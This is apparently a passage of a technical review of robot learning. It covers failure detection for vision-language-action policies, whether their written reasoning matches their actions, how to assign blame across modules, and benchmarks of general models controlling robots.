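VLA-TuG has a clear advantage on simulated tasks that need an unfamiliar skill, but on the real robot both detectors are only slightly better than chance.

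VLA-TuG's calibration sets limits on both false alarms and missed failures, and gives no threshold if it can't meet both. It gave none in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated test runs, depending on the limits. When it gave a threshold, false alarms stayed within the limit on new tasks in 40% to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the other calibration methods.

How much an alarm means also depends on how often the robot fails. If q is the failure rate, d the share of failures detected and f the false-alarm rate, then

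P(failure | alarm) = qd / (qd + (1 − q)f)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of failed runs and raises a false alarm on 20% of successful ones. If the robot fails half the time, 80% of alarms are real. If it fails one time in ten, only 31% of alarms are real. A detector that is good enough for a poor policy may therefore interrupt a good one too often.

Detecting that a run is failing doesn't identify the cause. VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp. On new real-robot tasks, its top prediction was only 8% more accurate, in relative terms, than always naming the most common kind. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses a simpler formula that separates how much the robot's actions and the internal features each contribute to the detector's score, but this doesn't explain the VLA's mistake.

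### Does the written reasoning match the action?

Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they act, which might make them as easy to inspect as a pipeline. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the action, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose it. The paper compares two versions of a driving model on 200 examples and finds that further training often improved the planned path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

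*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a policy for robot arms that writes a short text before each chunk of ten actions. When the text included an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved as stated during the next chunk in 9.0% of cases and the opposite way in 14.9%. In the rest it barely moved. The 9.0% figure probably exaggerates the mismatch between text and action, because 81% of the texts included such an intention, and in many of those cases the arm may still have been approaching the object. That doesn't easily explain why the gripper moved the opposite way more often than it moved as stated.

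Correcting the robot's written reasoning made little difference to how often it succeeded. A monitor flagged 84% of the reasoning that a VLM judged incorrect and 13% of the reasoning it judged correct. Using the monitor to steer the text raised the accuracy of statements about what the gripper was holding from 69% to 90%, but the success rate over 1,509 episodes went from 78.9% to 78.3%. In a separate test of 100 episodes, DeepThinkVLA succeeded 86% of the time with its own text and 90% with gibberish, a difference that could be due to chance.

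The driving model Alpamayo 1.5 did change its driving in response to its written reasoning. In one scene, it was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow, but it drove on because the light for going straight was green. With corrected reasoning, it slowed down. The monitor flagged 86% of this model's incorrect reasoning and 10% of its correct reasoning. Steering the model reduced its collision rate on 300 difficult clips from 15.3% to 10.7%.

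DeepThinkVLA's reasoning text does sometimes affect what the robot does. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on ten tasks that share one scene, so that only language determines the goal. Changing the object names in the instruction lowered the success rate. Supplying the reasoning that the model would have written for the original instruction raised it by 47.8 percentage points, which was still 38.0 points below normal. The reasoning was the only source of the right goal in this test, whereas the instruction already supplied it in the tests by Karnik and colleagues. The text can apparently change which task the robot attempts, even though it is a poor predictor of the gripper's next movement.

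Text affects a robot's actions more reliably when a planner passes it to a separate policy. HiVLA usually failed when its planner's commands were wrong, so the commands clearly affect what the robot does. Still, someone reading a command can see what the policy received but can't tell whether the policy will succeed.

### When two modules are each slightly wrong

The TiPToP paper assigns each of the system's 55 failures to one source, but some failures have no single source. Suppose a grasp fails if the gripper is off by more than 2 cm. The depth estimate places the object 1.2 cm too far left, and a calibration error adds another 1.2 cm in the same direction. The gripper is then off by 2.4 cm, and correcting either error would have prevented the failure. If each module is blamed for every failure that fixing it would prevent, both modules are fully to blame for this one.

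Errors in two modules can also cancel. If one shifts the gripper 2.5 cm too far left and the other shifts it 2.5 cm too far right, the gripper still reaches the object, but fixing only one error makes it miss.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes this problem in a photo-captioning system in which one component detects objects, a second writes sentences and a third ranks them. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses one of its captions, "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The first component detected a blender that wasn't there, though with low confidence. The second wrote the odd caption and ranked it only 108th of 500, but the third still chose it. Each component made a mistake, and each could have compensated for the others.

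The 2016 researchers asked people to correct one component's output and then measured the effect on the whole system. The robot tests with perfect object labels use the same idea. *SETA* (2026) offers a statistical alternative for when nobody can supply the correct output. If Zᵢ measures how far module i's output deviates from what its specification allows, then

contribution of i = average of Zᵢ × (1 if the whole system fails, 0 if not)

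Dividing a module's deviation by the total for all modules gives its share of the blame. If two modules have equal deviations, each gets half. *SETA* also warns against blaming the first module that visibly fails, since a subtle earlier error may have caused the failure. But the score measures association, so a module whose harmless errors happen to occur in difficult scenes will get some of the blame.

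### Replacing one module

Few robot studies upgrade one module and then measure whether the whole system improves. OPEx is an exception, and its success rate rose modestly with stronger vision networks. Such gains aren't guaranteed. In the AgentSpec experiments, the same new memory module helped some combinations of modules and harmed others, so developers need to retest the whole system after changing one part.

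Replacing a module is easiest when the new one uses the same interface. OntoPlan needs only new facts to work in a new building, if its existing vocabulary can describe the place. Adding a robot ability takes more work because developers have to change both the vocabulary and the planner's action rules, and keep them consistent.

Other parts may also depend on how the old module behaved. The envelopes that Zhang and colleagues measured show where π0.5 usually moves, so a different policy would need new ones. Failure detectors that read a VLA's features have the same problem, since retraining the VLA changes those features. Updating VLA-TuG takes about seven seconds of training on one graphics processor, and labeling each failed run costs about one cent, but developers still have to run the new policy often enough to collect failures.

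A single network has no module to replace, but developers can correct it with more training, as Amin and colleagues did with T-shirt folding. Further training also changes weights that the network uses for other tasks, so developers need to retest those tasks too.

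## Which modules can a stronger general model replace?

Engineers built many robot modules because no general model could do the same job. If that was the only reason, these modules should become unnecessary as models improve, and we will learn little about newer systems from results on older ones. One way to test this is to compare how much help general models needed in 2025 with how much they need now.

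### The gap in 2025

*EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models that take images and text on 1,128 simulated tasks. In two sets of household tasks, the model chose from ready-made actions such as "find an apple". In a third set, it controlled a robot arm by outputting numbers for the gripper's position, angle and open or closed state. In a fourth, it navigated in small steps.

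Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best scores on the household sets, 64.0% and 68.0%. GPT-4o had the best score on the arm tasks, but it was only 28.9%, even though a separate detector drew boxes around the objects and the model also received their estimated positions. Both models are now long out of date, but the test still shows how much help models needed.

The household scores also depended on help from the simulator, which did the searching when a model chose "find an apple". GPT-4o scored 58.0% on one household set without images and 56.3% with them, whereas removing images from low-level tasks cut performance by 40% to 70%. The gap between planning and control was therefore partly due to software doing most of the work in the planning tasks and less in the control tasks.

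### A model that writes the robot's program

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) varied this help on purpose. A model writes a Python program that calls functions for perception and movement. With high-level functions, a program to lift a red cube takes only a few lines: get a grasp for "red cube", move there, close the gripper and move up. With basic functions, the program has to do more of the work:

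1. Call a segmentation network to outline the cube in the camera image.
2. Pass the outline and a depth image to a grasp network, which proposes grasps.
3. Choose a grasp and convert it from the camera's coordinates to the world's.
4. Call a solver that finds joint angles to put the gripper there.
5. Move the joints, close the gripper and lift.

The conversion in step 3 is a matrix product,

T(world, gripper) = T(world, camera) × T(camera, gripper)

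where each T holds the position and orientation of the second item relative to the first. A mistake here sends the arm to the wrong place even if the model has identified the right cube.

Fu and colleagues tested 12 models on seven tasks, with 100 trials per task in each version of the test. The easiest version supplied exact object positions and high-level functions. The next kept those functions but estimated positions from camera data. The last two supplied only basic functions, first with usage examples and then without. Average success fell with each version. Programs that failed to run explain only part of the drop.

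In the hardest version, programs the researchers wrote averaged 88.5%, 56 percentage points above the best model. The researchers could debug their programs first, while each model had one attempt.

Letting the models try again recovered much of the loss. Most models improved when they received error messages and printed output after each attempt. Adding the camera image to this text made results worse, but adding a separate VLM's description of what had changed made them better. With these descriptions and repeated attempts, Gemini 3 Pro did better using basic functions than it had using high-level functions in a single attempt, although this required an extra module to describe the scene.

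The full system, CaP-Agent0, also reuses nine helper functions from earlier successful programs and merges several candidate programs into one. Using only basic functions, it matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks, but unlike them, it could retry. On the altered LIBERO tasks, it averaged 18%, compared with 13% for the weaker π0.5 and 53% for Pigey.

Ordinary code took over some of the checking. In one simulated trial, the model's program estimated the cube's height from the depth image, found that the cube was still on the table and repeated the grasp.

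Writing such programs doesn't necessarily require a large model. Fu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder by trial and error in simulation with high-level functions. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Task | Before training | After training | Human program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulated | 25 | 80 | 93 |
| Stack two cubes, simulated | 4 | 44 | 73 |
| Wipe a spill, simulated | 30 | 93 | 100 |
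| Lift a cube, real arm | 24 | 84 | 92 |
| Stack two cubes, real arm | 12 | 76 | 84 |

Before training, the model often moved the gripper to the cube's destination and opened it without first picking up the cube. Training corrected this planning mistake, while the supplied functions still handled perception and grasping. Even the human-written programs failed in more than a quarter of the simulated stacking trials, so better planning alone wouldn't make this system fully reliable. Fu and colleagues also say programs remain brittle for tasks such as insertion and pouring, and suggest leaving those movements to a VLA.

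### One look, one movement

In GPT-Policy, the general model does more of the work. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the system, and there the model chooses the gripper's position and angle itself, whereas the version in *LADDER* could call a ready-made grasp.

At each decision, GPT-6 Astra receives the instruction, new camera images, the measured state of the arms and the result of its last action. It then requests one movement, a short sequence of movements or a change to the gripper. For a movement from p₀ to p₁, software draws a straight line

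p(s) = (1 − s)p₀ + s p₁, with s going from 0 to 1

and finds joint angles for points along it. On two of the three robots described, these points are at most 5 mm apart, and the software rejects the request if the gripper would be more than 2 mm or about one degree off. Otherwise it sets a safe speed, moves the arm and returns new images. The planner doesn't check for collisions, and Cheng and colleagues repeatedly saw the robot's two arms hit each other.

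The ablations changed the model's guidance but not its tools, so they don't show how success depends on the primitives. Each condition had three trials. The video showed a person doing the towel and notebook tasks, and a robot under human control doing the other two.

| Task | Instruction only | With video | With video and recorded movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a red towel | 0 | 2 | Not tested |
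| Pick up a notebook | 0 | 2 | Not tested |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Remove and reinsert a plug | 0 | 0 | 2 |

(One sentence in the paper gives zero successes for the plug with recorded movements, but the results table gives two, and the surrounding text fits the table.)

Three trials are too few to judge any one task, but when the tasks are pooled, the model succeeded in none of 12 trials with the instruction alone and in 9 of 12 with the fullest guidance it received. That gap is far too large to be chance. The model's general knowledge evidently wasn't enough to work out how to handle these objects. It succeeded in all three trials on each of six other tasks, including arranging fruit to match a picture and playing noughts and crosses, but those tasks had no comparison condition.

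GPT-Policy is also slow. On the tabletop tasks, each decision took 12 to 20 seconds on average, about as long as TiPToP needed for an entire simple task with crackers. One successful attempt to pick up the towel took 16 minutes and used about 5 million tokens. An attempt without the video got only about halfway after 25 minutes and 12 million tokens.

### Ten models in the Embodied Agent Arena

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a much broader test, the Embodied Agent Arena. Its 1,000 cases cover geometry, spatial reasoning, where to touch an object, task planning and robot manipulation. Of these, 832 come from 32 existing benchmarks and data sets, and the other 168 are new questions about geometry. In the planning tasks and most of the manipulation tasks, a run counts as a success only if it meets the whole goal.

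The table shows success rates in per cent for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Spatial reasoning | Task planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4 | 80.3 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6 | 70.1 | 44.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0 | 63.7 | 24.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5 | 48.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 68.9 | 36.9 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.6 | 31.2 | 20.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 48.0 | 19.1 | 11.0 |

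Manipulation was the weakest of these three skills for all ten models. The best score, 47.8%, has a 95% interval of 41% to 55%, so the test doesn't clearly separate the top three. Giving each source of manipulation tasks equal weight would put Gemini 4 Argon ahead of Opus 5.5.

The models used the tools each benchmark supplied, from complete pick-and-place actions to individual movements, so these scores also don't measure control without modules. Huang and colleagues added no perception or control modules of their own, and they didn't test a VLA or a pipeline on the same tasks.

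Good spatial reasoning didn't guarantee good planning. Qwen 3.8 Max almost matched Astra on spatial questions but completed fewer than half as many planning tasks. Good planning didn't guarantee good control either. Astra planned far better than Opus 5.5 but scored lower on manipulation. Opus's planning and manipulation scores were both low and nearly equal.

Several manipulation failures involved contact. In simulation, Opus 5.5 picked up a cube, placed a sphere and stacked cubes, but it failed to insert a peg or plug in a charger. The charger had to be within 5 mm of the correct position and about 11 degrees of the correct angle. In the sphere task, DeepSeek's model brought the gripper to within 2.8 mm of the requested position, but four later checks found that the gripper wasn't holding the sphere.

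The models also struggled with long sequences of goals. In one group of ten tasks with five goals each, Astra and Fable 5.1 usually completed the first goal, but Astra reached the third seven times and Fable 5.1 never did. Correcting the code was rarely enough to complete a sequence. Across all ten models, 65 runs of these tasks had a programming error. The model later produced code that ran properly in 62 of those runs, but it completed the whole sequence in only three.

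The models also did not reliably detect whether they had succeeded. No model completed any of the eight tasks in which a simulated body had to sit down. On the same couch task, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek's model each issued a command to sit, reported being seated and stopped. Asking a model to review its answers can also reduce its accuracy. On 18 spatial questions, Qwen 3.5 27B corrected one wrong answer but changed two right answers to wrong ones.

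Token counts are a poor guide to how long a task takes. Gemini 4 Argon used 158,000 tokens and took 437 seconds to reach a chair, while DeepSeek's model used 938,000 tokens and took 406 seconds. In seven recorded navigation and sitting runs, more than 98% of the tokens were input, because the model reprocesses images and earlier steps at each decision.

### Which jobs has the general model taken over?

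The table shows which part of each system does each job.

| Job | EmbodiedBench arm tasks | CaP-X with basic functions | GPT-Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the object | Separate detector | Separate networks that the program calls | General model |
| Measure its position | Separate estimator | Depth camera and calculations in the program | General model, from ordinary images |
| Choose a grasp | General model | Grasp network proposes, program chooses | General model |
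| Order the steps | General model | General model | General model |
| Check the result | General model | General model, often with a second VLM | General model |
| Compute joint angles | Software | Software | Software |

General models have had the most success taking over the jobs of recognising objects and ordering steps. They can also check results, but the sitting tasks show that their judgement isn't dependable.

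A model can measure distance, for example, but not precisely enough. In the Arena's new geometry questions, Astra correctly judged which of two points was farther away 96.3% of the time, but its distance estimates were off by 10.4% on average, or about 7 cm for an object 70 cm away. Rescaling all its estimates by the same factor to correct for consistent over- or underestimation would still leave an error of 3.8%, or nearly 3 cm. A stereo camera like TiPToP's would be off by about 1 cm at that distance if it mismatched a point by one pixel. The comparison is rough because the Arena's scenes differ from TiPToP's.

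A model can partly make up for poor distance estimates by moving closer and looking again, which may be how GPT-Policy works without a depth camera. But each extra look takes 12 to 20 seconds, so a depth camera or a grasp network can still be worth having after a general model has learned to work without it.

There is even less reason to have a general model compute joint angles. The shape of the arm is known, so conventional software can calculate the angles and test whether they put the gripper in the right place.

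### Letting the VLA take over planning

Developers can also extend a VLA until it no longer needs a separate planner. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about 5 billion parameters. Physical Intelligence trained it on demonstrations from many robots, videos of people, web data, and robots' own attempts, including failed ones.

Training on such mixed data can teach a robot to imitate an average of good and bad attempts. Ai and colleagues therefore label the robot data with the speed of each attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. When running the robot, they ask for a fast, high-quality attempt with no mistakes. Training can also include a phrase describing the next step and images of how the scene should look soon afterwards. The images can show details the phrase leaves out, such as how to hold a fridge handle.

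π0.7 reportedly makes espresso as well as specialised models trained by trial and error, without extra training for that task. It also folded a T-shirt on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot. The model can also process recent video, so it replaces some functions of a separate memory module.

However, the VLA does only part of the planning. A high-level policy with the same architecture produces the phrase for the next step, and a separate image model, built from a 14-billion-parameter model, produces the goal images. To teach the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person first coached it through the steps. The developers could then train the high-level policy on that coaching, so the plan for this new task originally came from a person.

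Google DeepMind has also kept the high-level model separate from the action model. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a November paper from Grid Robotics, lists the Gemini Robotics systems, including work from 2026, among those in which a high-level VLM passes each subtask to an action model.

### Will larger training runs make the structure unnecessary?

The case for scale starts with language models. Ai and colleagues argue that broad abilities emerge from large and varied training data, and that language models can combine what they have learned to solve new problems. Earlier vision-language-action models (VLAs) mostly lacked this ability, and π0.7 is an attempt to provide it through more varied data and more detailed prompts.

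Hand-built functions can also limit a capable model. Fu and colleagues found that high-level functions raise success but restrict what a program can do. With basic functions, one model wrote a program that searched for a "brown spill" with one network and, if that failed, searched for "stain" and "brown liquid" with another. A model with only a fixed "find object" function couldn't have added that fallback. On this view, developers should remove high-level functions once models can manage without them.

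Grid Robotics argues for keeping a slow reasoning system above fast control. It divides a robot's work among three systems:

- System 2 interprets the request, plans, chooses tools and checks the outcome. It consists of a general model and the software around it.
- System 1 contains the skills that System 2 can call, such as a VLA, a detector or a motion planner.
- System 0 controls the body continuously and keeps it stable.

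The division exists mainly because a robot's body needs control while a large model is still computing. Suppose a robot is grasping a red cup when someone says, "Not the red cup, the blue one." A fast monitor interrupts System 2, which cancels the grasp and makes a new plan while System 0 keeps the arm steady. The software has to confirm that the arm has stopped before it sends a conflicting command. Physical mistakes can also be impossible to undo, so *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* calls for checking each outcome before choosing the next action.

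The results support the view that scaled-up general models can replace separate perception and planning modules. In 2025, GPT-4o received the objects' bounding boxes and positions and still failed most of the arm tasks. A year later, GPT-6 Astra could unscrew a bottle cap using ordinary images and a demonstration. The tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't measure a trend, but general models clearly need less help than they did.

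The evidence that a stronger general model can replace modules is weaker for tasks involving physical contact, where the best planners still often fail. Training on more robot data may help more with these tasks, as π0.7's laundry and espresso results suggest. General training and robot training seem to fix different weaknesses, and none of these studies shows a single model that combines Astra's planning with π0.7's dexterity.

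The case for running fast control below slow reasoning is strong at current speeds. If GPT-Policy takes 15 seconds to decide, a can rolling at 5 cm a second moves 75 cm in that time. This supports splitting the work by time scale, but a single network such as π0.5 can do that too. Grid Robotics itself says that one model may fill several of its roles. That makes the framework useful for describing robots but hard to disprove, since almost any robot with a motor controller fits it.

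Both cases have trouble checking whether a task succeeded. Larger models still mark tasks as complete too early, and moving the check to System 2 doesn't help if System 2 is one of those models. Physical measurements can catch some of these mistakes. For example, a CaP-X program measured the cube's height, and Pigey used the gripper's width to tell whether it was holding something. Such checks are among the parts most worth keeping as models improve, because they add little overhead and don't rely on the judgement that produced the action.

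A better test of the argument over scale would remove one module at a time from the same robot and repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. CaP-X comes closest. It tests 12 models at four levels of help, but its move from high-level to basic functions changes perception, grasping and motion together, so it can't show which of the three a stronger model could replace first.
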